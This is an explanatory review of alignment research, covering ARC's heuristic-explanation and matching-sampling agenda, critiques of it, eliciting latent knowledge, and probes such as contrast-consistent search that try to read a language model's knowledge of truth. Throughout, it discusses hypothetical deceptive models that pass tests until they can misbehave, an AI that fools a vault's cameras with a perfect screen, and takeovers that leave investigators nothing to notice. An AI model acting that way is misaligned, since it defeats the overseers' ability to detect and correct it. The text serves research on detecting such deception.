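*A computational no coincidence principle* (2025) illustrates the idea with prime numbers. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. At the time, mathematicians could explain this heuristically, but their proof relied on strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

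ARC turned the principle into a conjecture about circuits. Vaintrob describes the kind of property involved. Imagine a circuit with 5 output bits that never outputs 00000. If it has 20 input bits, there are about a million possible inputs, and a random function would avoid 00000 on all of them with a probability of

$$\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{2^{20}} < 10^{-14{,}000}.$$

So there should be a reason a circuit does this, and often the reason is simple, for example that its last bit is always 1. The hope is that such reasons always exist and are short enough to write down and use.

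Nobody knows whether that is true. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, reported in 2025 that he and his colleagues had failed to find a simple heuristic argument for the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain grids of 1s and −1s exist. Most mathematicians expected the conjecture to be true, so ARC was more or less committed to saying either that they were wrong or that there was a simple explanation no one had found. Logic and cryptography also pose problems for the principle. Vaintrob expects any sufficiently ambitious version of it to be false or unprovable, though he thinks limited versions could still be useful.

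### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a more concrete goal. According to its matching sampling principle, a good explanation should let an estimator predict a network's average behavior at least as well as one could by running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

The estimator has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the basic rule is that the estimator must never assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. For example, a network might have $2^n$ possible inputs and a rough argument might suggest that its average output is 0, yet it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Random sampling would suggest an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator returns $100/2^n$, because it keeps the estimate of 0 for every input it hasn't checked. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs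 1.

This makes sense if the network might be deceptive, even though it looks odd. A model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave would also pass the first 100 tests.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the principle for a network $M_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. It says that there is an estimator $G$ for each network architecture, and an explanation $\pi$ for each choice of parameters, that meet these conditions:

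- The explanation is at most a constant factor longer than the list of parameters.
- For any error tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator takes about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- The estimator is mechanistic, and its average squared error is no worse than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

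Here $x$ is the random input to average over, and $c$ determines the question. Without $c$, the explanation could contain just the answer. The same explanation has to work for random choices of $c$, so it has to describe the network well enough to answer many questions.

For the function $\max(0, x)$ with a standard normal input, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would allow as much time as 100 runs take and a squared error of $0.01 \times 0.341 = 0.0034$. Its square root is 0.058, the same as the earlier standard error.

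If a method always matches sampling, ARC expects it to do far better when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one in a million chance. If an explanation shows that the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Sampling would need around $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this directly, but only about 3 million to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

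An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a stronger version of the principle, in which a second program builds the explanation during training, in about the same time as the training itself. This could double the computation needed, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. In 2021, ARC had wanted a solution that used only a little more computation than ordinary training.

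By the end of 2025 ARC had an algorithm for random multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, that matched sampling in experiments, along with a sketch of a proof. It had also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained. In 2026 it started a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random networks.

These results are much more definite than anything ARC had in 2022. But a random network has learned nothing, so the estimator needs no explanation, and the results do not test whether ARC can explain what a network learns in training. ARC also has a collection of tiny trained networks called AlgZoo, one of which has 432 parameters. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

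### Vaintrob's objection and Hilton's reply

Hilton's 2024 survey includes a diagram with heuristic explanations at the bottom. Arrows lead from them to anomaly detection and low probability estimation, then to ELK, and finally to AI systems that stay safe as they become more capable. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had spent about three months at ARC that spring, objected that too much in the diagram depends on heuristic explanations. He thought heuristic arguments were worth studying, but had seen only vague associations to support basing everything else on them.

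Vaintrob compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid programs. He objected that anyone can draw a diagram with a favorite idea at its root. He thought a better theory of independence would not automatically settle which of two interpretations of a network is more correct. He wanted ARC to try more particular cases, such as the part of an image network that deals with the texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no guess about what to treat as independent there.

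Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read, and said his reply did not fully answer it. He was comfortable defending the general search for a mathematical account of explanation, but thought ARC had spent too long on one very specific version. He also pointed out that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the parts of a network in terms people understand, had rarely beaten simple methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this was an unfair test for a young science, because by the same test Darwin would have got no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

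In April 2025 Vaintrob took back part of his criticism, that ARC was forcing logic and statistics together for no good reason. After a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he saw that a full explanation of a circuit might need both. A circuit might always output 0 because its last step depends on whether some theorem is true, or it might output 1 more often than 0 because many of its gates usually output 1. He became more optimistic about the agenda, but still did not think ARC's results were exciting enough to show that the field was productive. The 2024 experiment on rare outputs supports that doubt.

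### Obstacles seen from inside

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plans. A few months later, with ARC's support, he published a series of posts about the obstacles. Christiano replied to some of them in 2026.

The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. The network contains no deeper reason, so an explanation has to include the fact as a given. But an explanation could then also include "this model behaves nicely when asked" as a given, and it would miss the deception it was supposed to find.

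Christiano answers that an explanation should take only facts about the data as given, and should prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible learning system would not adopt it as a basic fact. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone, including things it was once willing to take as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. It has yet to show that it can separate what follows from computation from facts about the data in a model trained on real data.

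Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory of gravity. A search for better explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's laws before it got to the model's deception. In 2025 ARC hoped to direct the search toward dangerous behavior, but Matolcsi saw no good plan for doing so. Christiano says the search no longer needs such direction. The plan is now cleaner but more ambitious. ARC imagines a single explanation, about as large as the network, that captures everything the network has learned, and the estimator can work out the remaining details when someone asks about them.

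**Explanations that rely on goals.** You expect to find food in a shop because competent people have the job of stocking its shelves. Similarly, one could explain the forecast that the SmartVault's cameras will show a diamond by saying that a competent AI is trying to make them show one. That would be true whether the AI protects the diamond or puts a screen in front of the cameras. Matolcsi never found out where ARC would draw the line on such explanations. This objection of his is the most relevant to ELK, because such an explanation would make the tampered case look normal.

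Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at roughly 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. He still thought the research might produce a useful technique along the way.

### Did ARC leave ELK behind?

By June 10, 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had published a new account of its plans, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Researchers would watch a model during training, turn the structure they find into advice for an estimator, estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. He thinks it would cure deception if it worked, but nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he does not think anyone at ARC can spell out how it would work. It is ["mostly on the back burner"](Winer) while ARC tries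 to understand why models perform well.

Christiano spent part of the intervening years in government as technical lead of the US AI Safety Institute and its successor. In the second half of 2026, he announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director. ARC was still small, with five full-time researchers including Christiano. Its former project for testing AI models had become a separate organization, METR.

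Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about their behavior that sampling cannot answer. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

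In 2022, ARC gave up on training a reporter, and Hilton's survey confirms that it had dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 report. ARC continued to pursue ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection, and the survey still presents ELK as one purpose of explanations. By 2026, though, ARC had postponed the part of the plan that deals with ELK directly.

The current plan could still help with some of the same dangers. In the discussion under his announcement, Christiano describes asking an estimator how likely an incident would be to look terrible if people investigated it. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, even if nobody ever investigates. But this does not cover a takeover that would leave investigators with nothing to notice, as with the perfect screen in the SmartVault. Christiano acknowledges the gap and says that ARC will eventually have to work out how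 to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations.

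## Can a model's knowledge be found without labels?

While the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was turning to explanations, a group of academics tried a more direct approach. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes to answer yes-or-no questions from a language model's activations, without giving the probes any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that if a clear statement is true, its negation is false, and vice versa. They expected few features other than truth to have this property inside a model, so a probe that always gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation might be detecting what the model knows.

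### How contrast-consistent search works

The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true, but they don't need to know which. They run both texts, called a contrast pair and written $x^+$ and $x^-$, through the language model and record the activations.

The most obvious difference between the two halves is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Suppose one activation is the sum of two numbers: 5 if the text ends in "Yes" or −5 if it ends in "No", and 1 if the text is true or −1 if it is false. The "Yes" texts then have values of 6 or 4. If half are true, their average is 5, and subtracting it leaves 1 for a true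 text and −1 for a false one. The "No" texts also end up at 1 and −1, so only the difference between true and false remains.

A linear probe then computes a score $s$ from these normalized activations and turns it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true, the loss for the pair is

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

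The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. For the pair (0.9, 0.2) it is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The second term measures confidence and is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to zero. For the same pair it is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the total loss is 0.05. For (0.5, 0.5), the first term is zero but the second is 0.25. Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything.

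Training adjusts the probe to lower the average loss over all pairs. To answer a question, the researchers average $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. If $p^+$ is 0.9 and $p^-$ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which they read as "Yes".

Training can sort the questions into two groups without settling which group has the answer "Yes". A probe that outputs (1, 0) for every pair whose "Yes" text is true has a loss of zero, but so does a probe that outputs (0, 1) for the same pairs. Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on the test questions and kept the one with the higher accuracy, so they used the correct answers for this one choice. They also describe a way to choose without those answers. A statement of the form "A and B" is true less often than either A or B alone, so the group that grows when one joins statements this way should be the false one.

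*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) examines where labels enter a related method and also finds that it needs one such choice. The paper builds each pair from a correct and an incorrect completion of a sentence, which requires knowing the right answer in advance. Adding "Yes" and "No" instead avoids this.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, using an average of nine prompt wordings per dataset. The tasks included judging whether a movie review is positive, identifying an article's topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the ending that fits a story. They used 1,000 examples from nearly every dataset, with equal numbers of each answer, and kept 40% for testing.

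"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared contrast-consistent search (CCS) with the model's zero-shot answers, which it gives when asked directly without any examples. Some models lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so the paper also tested a calibrated version of these answers, with the threshold shifted until half fell on each side. It used a probe trained on the correct labels to estimate the best accuracy CCS could reach.

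| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Main direction of variation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 83.7% |

The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was on average four percentage points more accurate than the calibrated answers, which closes about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels. More than half of this gain comes from T5 alone. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the calibrated answers.

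A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than training on each dataset separately. This transfer makes it less likely that CCS had found only quirks of individual datasets.

In the experiment closest to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Burns and his co-authors tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting the prompt with a series of incorrectly answered questions. A language model learns to continue text in the same style, so it might go on giving wrong answers even if it internally represented the right ones. This did not work on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy was 83.8% on the same prompts and 82.1% on normal ones.

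The result is striking, but a footnote in the paper makes it harder to interpret. Correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had much the same effect, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unfamiliar, not because it was imitating errors. The result also depended on which part of the model was probed. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the answer. Probes on the encoder remained accurate, while the accuracy of those on the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. So CCS can stay accurate when a model's answers get worse, but nobody had shown that it could detect when a model's answer contradicts its own knowledge.

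### Why labels might matter for superhuman models

Burns avoided labels mainly because people will not be able to correctly label everything a superhuman model knows. A method that uses no labels cannot copy people's labeling mistakes, such as answering "Yes" because the SmartVault's screen looks perfect.

Burns also argued that success on ordinary questions is better evidence about superhuman models if the method doesn't use labels. Training on human feedback may work well as long as people can judge the answers, but that is weak evidence of what will happen once they can't. With CCS, there is no obvious point at which the method has to change, because the unlabeled training set could include questions that nobody can answer, and researchers could treat them like any others.

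This argument assumes that a superhuman model would represent the truth of a sentence much as current models do. Burns put the chance of this at about 75% to 80%, including cases where a small change to the model's training or prompt would make it so. He saw two main risks. A model might know a great deal without connecting it to language, as with MuZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level. Or CCS might find what a human would say instead of what the model believes. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only what a human would say.

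Burns and colleagues kept two parts of the 2021 problem: they did not trust the model's own answers, and they did not use human labels to train the probe. But they did not address the worst case, and instead treated ELK as a problem people could make progress on with existing models. People already knew the answers to all their questions, which were therefore like the SmartVault rows that a human can check, where a human simulator does as well as a direct translator. The questions also used ordinary human concepts, which avoids most of the difficulty of translating from an unfamiliar ontology, and none of the models had a reason to deceive anyone.

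Burns suggested a way to tell a feature that tracks the model's own view from one that tracks human opinion. If a question is too hard for any human, the feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 50%, while the other may give one close to 0% or 100%. This could work for an unsolved scientific question, but it fails for the perfect screen, where people are confident and wrong.

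### How much does the consistency loss contribute?

The table's column for the main direction of variation comes from a second method in the same paper. For each contrast pair, Burns and colleagues subtracted the normalized activations of the "No" text from those of the "Yes" text. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The method answers each pair according to which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. In the earlier example with one activation, the difference is $1 - (-1) = 2$ when the "Yes" text is true and −2 when the "No" text is true. If nothing else makes the differences vary as much, the main direction separates true answers from false ones.

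This method does not use consistency or confidence, yet its average accuracy was 70.1%, only 1.1 points below CCS. Another variant, which looks for a direction along which the differences fall into two clusters, reached 70.2%. In 2023 Scott Emmons cited these figures to argue that the contrast pairs accounted for nearly all of CCS's performance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, largely agreed after running their own experiments. They also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer to a question more often than expected from two independent methods with those accuracies.

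The two methods are less different than they look. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show this by writing $X$ and $Y$ for the scores that a direction gives to the two halves of a pair. Normalization makes both averages zero, so the variance that PCA tries to maximize is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY].$$

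The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when the two halves have scores with opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore already favors the kind of direction that CCS is meant to find. So consistency may matter after all, but it doesn't identify truth any better than looking for the largest contrast between the two halves.

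For the same reason, the share of questions whose answer is "Yes" matters. Every dataset in the original experiments was balanced, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail on imbalanced ones. In the one-activation example, suppose the "Yes" text is true for 90% of the questions. The variance of the differences that comes from truth falls from 4 to 1.44, so another feature can more easily dominate. If "Yes" is always the right answer, the variance from truth is zero, because normalization has removed truth along with the word "Yes". Someone checking a set of plans that are nearly all safe could easily have this problem and, without labels, might not know it.

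### Random probes and twenty truth directions

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested how much the training adds by measuring the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights. On some easy datasets, these probes averaged 75% accuracy.

Part of the reason is that the researchers choose which group means "Yes" after seeing the results, so a probe that gets only 25% of the answers right counts as 75% accurate. With 400 test questions, this choice would raise the average score of coin-flip guesses only from 50% to about 52%. Random probes can reach 75% only if true and false texts are already far apart in the model's activations. Burns agreed that later work should use random probes as a baseline. He added that going from 75% to 95%, as CCS did in some of these cases, still removes four-fifths of the errors.

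To look for other probes that would work as well as the first, Roger then trained a second CCS probe that could not use the first one's direction, a third that could use neither of the first two directions, and so on. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, for instance, the first probe trained on all the datasets together was 92% accurate, and the next was 91%.

This could mean that the model has many different features resembling truth, but the probes could also be detecting a single feature in different ways. Suppose every true text produces twenty activations of 1 and every false text produces twenty activations of −1. A probe could read any one of these activations and classify the texts perfectly. The 20 possible probes point in different directions, but they all detect the same feature, which could be removed by subtracting the average of the 20 activations from each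 of them. Roger found something similar in the real models. After he removed the single direction that connects the average true text to the average false one, accuracy fell to about 50%, even for probes trained with labels.

Burns thought the 20 probes probably separated the same two clusters. If so, the choice of probe may not matter on familiar questions. To find out whether it matters for ELK, researchers would need questions on which the probes disagree, especially ones where human opinion differs from the model's knowledge.

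Roger also found that the probes were often inconsistent on new questions. Always guessing 0.4 gives a loss of $(0.4-0.6)^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.2$, and trained probes sometimes did worse than this on the test set. They can still be accurate because the final answer is based on an average of the probability of "Yes" and one minus the probability of "No". If a probe outputs (0.95, 0.9), it gives both "Yes" and "No" a high probability, and the loss is about 1.53. But the average of 0.95 and $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ is 0.525, so the answer is still "Yes". CCS often found a useful direction, but its outputs were not reliable probabilities.

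### Why any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, showed that the loss has a more basic problem. Let $h(q)$ be any feature of a question $q$ that is either 0 or 1. It might be 1 when the question contains an even number of letters. Now take a probe with these outputs:

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q).$$

The consistency term is

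$$\big[h(q) - \big(1 - (1 - h(q))\big)\big]^2 = \big[h(q) - h(q)\big]^2 = 0.$$

Since $h(q)$ is 0 or 1, either $h(q)$ or $1-h(q)$ is zero, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's final answer is the average of $h(q)$ and $1-(1-h(q))$, which is $h(q)$. A probe that outputs whether a question has an even number of letters can therefore have zero loss.

CCS can also find a feature that represents what a human would say, because human beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. In the perfect screen example, the diamond is gone but the cameras still show it in place. For the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", the direct translator assigns "yes" and "no" probabilities of (0, 1), while the human simulator assigns (1, 0). Both have zero loss, so CCS avoids training on the incorrect human label but still can't distinguish the two reporters.

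Farquhar and colleagues also show that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be changed to give an arbitrary set of answers while its loss stays the same. Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe. A linear probe may be unable to compute the feature from the activations, and one that can may still be hard to find. The theorems only rule out the argument that a low loss is a sign that the probe has found truth. Whether CCS finds truth in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations, so the researchers tried to change which ones did.

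### Planted words and an invented character

In their simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of a set of movie reviews and "Shed" to the rest. They ran the reviews through Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. The probes were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones when the reviews were unaltered. After the words were added, their accuracy was no better than chance, and many of them identified the added word perfectly. PCA also found the added word. A probe trained with labels could still tell which reviews were positive, so the information was still present.

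CCS finds the planted word even though both halves of a contrast pair end in the same word. A probe that only detected "Banana" would output (1, 1) for a pair ending in that word and have a loss of 2. A low loss requires a feature that differs between the two halves, such as whether the text combines "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Laurito and colleagues suggest that language models represent such combinations as separate directions, and cite evidence for this.

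Ending a movie review with the word "banana" is unnatural, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction. They told the model that Alice is an expert on movie reviews and that everyone agrees with her, then added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected, but it showed the same pattern when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

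Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may just be detecting whether two words match, since Alice's opinion contains the word "positive" or "negative" and so does the answer at the end of the prompt. The result could also be read as CCS finding the beliefs of a simulated character, which would be close to finding a human simulator, but word matching is a simpler explanation.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice never states her opinion about the text being classified. The model had to sort short texts by topic after seeing three examples of Alice's answers. In one version of the prompt, she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on other topics. This is better evidence that a probe can pick up a character's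 view, but the effect is less robust. PCA mostly kept giving the right answer, and the instruction-trained version of T5 was accurate with either prompt. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

The third kind of test used ordinary changes in wording. Farquhar and colleagues presented some questions as already answered by a careful "Professor Smith", and this made the label-free probes for Chinchilla more accurate. Laurito and colleagues found the same with Mistral-7B, a smaller model. CCS's accuracy rose from 66% with a plain prompt to 76% with the professor prompt, and PCA's rose from 66% to 79%. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was present in both cases, but the label-free methods found it more easily with the professor prompt. Without correct answers to check against, researchers can't tell which prompt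 to use.

Burns had expected some confusion of this kind, but thought a model would consistently represent only a few features that resemble truth, so researchers could find them all and work out which one was the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent, so adding more logical rules to the loss might not help. Their experiments show that CCS has no way to choose between such features, but not how many of them a model has.

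### Repairs and later tests

Laurito and colleagues propose cluster normalization, which corrects for planted words before any probe is applied to the activations. The method first averages the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. One half is true and the other false, so the average should contain little information about which is which, but it still reflects the planted word. The method then clusters these averages automatically and normalizes each cluster separately. Within the "Banana" cluster, the feature that combines the planted word with the answer depends only on the answer, so subtracting the average removes that feature.

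On movie reviews with random words added, cluster normalization raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77%, and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the distraction was Alice's stated opinion, CCS improved from 56% to 77%, but PCA only from 68% to 69%. With Professor Smith, cluster normalization made almost no difference. Laurito and colleagues conclude that it can remove a distracting feature but cannot separate a model's knowledge from that of someone it simulates, which is the problem that matters most for ELK.

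Others worked on the loss itself. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) proposed a new loss that seemed to give somewhat higher accuracy. Schouten and Bloem (2025) turned CCS into an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Accuracy stayed about the same. The research group EleutherAI also built on CCS in its work on ELK. Changes like these can make the search more reliable, but they do not specify which consistent feature it should find.

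*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, without using a probe. It uses a language model to measure how well the labels predict one another. If two labels contradict each other, for example because two different answers to the same math problem are both marked true, the method tries the consistent alternatives and keeps one if the overall score improves. For small training sets, training a model on the finished labels has worked as well as training on correct ones. The method still needs a concept that stands out to the model, which was also the weak point of CCS.

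In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods under conditions that the usual datasets avoid. They also tested probes trained with labels on an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers), hoping the probes would work on harder tasks too. This is much like ARC's first strategy for training a reporter.

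- **Distracting features.** Some of the math solutions came with a character's approval or extra punctuation. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were accurate. Most of them did better at detecting whether a statement leaned left or right, even though the prompt asked about accuracy.
- **Unbalanced data.** The task was to detect malicious computer commands. In some versions, 99% or even 100% of the training examples were safe.
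- **Questions with no clear answer.** The researchers mixed math problems with political opinions such as liberal or conservative claims about what ought to happen. A good method should be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions.

All existing methods did significantly worse under these three conditions, and none worked reliably under any of them. Probes trained on easy examples failed too, which suggests that a few trustworthy labels are not enough to fix the problem. Canavan and colleagues then tried combining several label-free predictors, in case at least one had found the right feature. They also tried mixing label-free training with labels from the easy task. Both approaches sometimes helped, but not reliably.

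## What did probes trained on labelled statements add?

Burns had wanted a method that didn't depend on human labels. In 2023 several academic groups instead trained probes on statements that people had marked true or false. With these labels, they could test whether a probe trained on one subject works on another, and whether the model itself uses the information the probe detects.

### Testing on a topic the probe has not seen

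In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) began with the guess that a language model represents internally whether a statement is true because this helps it predict the next words. Text that says the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, while text that says the Earth orbits the sun is more likely to move on to other planets.

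Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. They generated most of the statements from tables of facts, and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" becomes false when the 1 is replaced with another element's number. They ran the statements through two models with about 7 billion parameters each, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA 2-7b, and trained a small neural network to predict the labels from one layer's activations. This network can combine the activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe can.

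The probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best of the five layers tested, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for LLaMA 2. Asking OPT directly, with a few answered examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The probe's accuracy varied a lot by topic. For LLaMA 2, it was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements, perhaps because the model's training text contains less about elements.

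The probe was measuring more than the probability OPT assigned to a sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", but the probe put the chance of truth at 3% for the first and 62% for the second. The probe did much worse on 245 statements that OPT had written, where its accuracy was 56% to 64% depending on the layer. It called about 70% of them true when only 49% were.

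### The word "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger model, LLaMA-30b. The probes classified 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly. When they negated some of the statements, for example "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. So the probes had learned something that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not".

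One feature that would do this is how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are as closely associated in "The city of Paris is not in France" as in "The city of Paris is in France". A probe that detects association would therefore get every plain statement right and every negated one wrong.

More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original versions of the scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies, and accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. CCS also failed on pairs made of a plain sentence and its negation, where its accuracy was 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers they tried, it had learned to detect "not", giving sentences without a negation an average score of at least 0.97 and sentences with one an average of less than 0.04.

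### From reading a direction to changing it

A probe can also read information that the model never uses, such as a by-product of its calculation, so accuracy alone cannot show that the model relies on what the probe reads. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations along the probe's direction. If the model's answers change as predicted, the later layers must depend on something along that direction.

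Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They paired the questions with true and false answers and ran the 5,918 pairs through LLaMA-7B. To tell the true answers from the false ones, they trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on pairs held back from training.

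Li and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy in classifying answers and the model's accuracy in giving them. Part of the gap arises because the probe judges a finished answer, where guessing is right about half the time, while the model has to write one.

While the model wrote, they shifted the activations of the most accurate heads by

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta,$$

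where $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction, $\sigma$ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 33% to 67%. The paper's main score also requires answers to be informative, because a model can avoid every falsehood by saying "I have no comment". That score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

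For LLaMA-7B, the best direction raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%. A random direction raised it only to 31.2%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the gain. When both methods used the same small share of questions, putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5% and the intervention scored 43.5%. Directions learned from TruthfulQA also improved scores on three other sets of questions, but only by 1.5 to 5 points.

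### The difference-in-means probe

The shift worked best along the line from the average activations of false answers to the average activations of true ones. A probe that uses this line is called a difference-in-means probe. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the averages for true and false statements, its direction and score are

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s = \theta \cdot x.$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth* why this can be a better direction to push along than the one ordinary training finds. In a toy model with two activations, a true statement adds 2 to the first activation and a false one subtracts 2. A short sentence also adds $(1, 2)$ to the two activations, and a long one subtracts it.

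| Statement | Activations | Score along $(4, 0)$ | Score along $(2, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | $(3, 2)$ | 12 | 4 |
| True, long | $(1, -2)$ | 4 | 4 |
| False, short | $(-1, 2)$ | −4 | −4 |
| False, long | $(-3, -2)$ | −12 | −4 |

The true statements average $(2, 0)$ and the false ones $(-2, 0)$, so the difference in means is $(4, 0)$. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, would converge to the direction $(2, -1)$, because that direction leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Both probes classify all four statements correctly.

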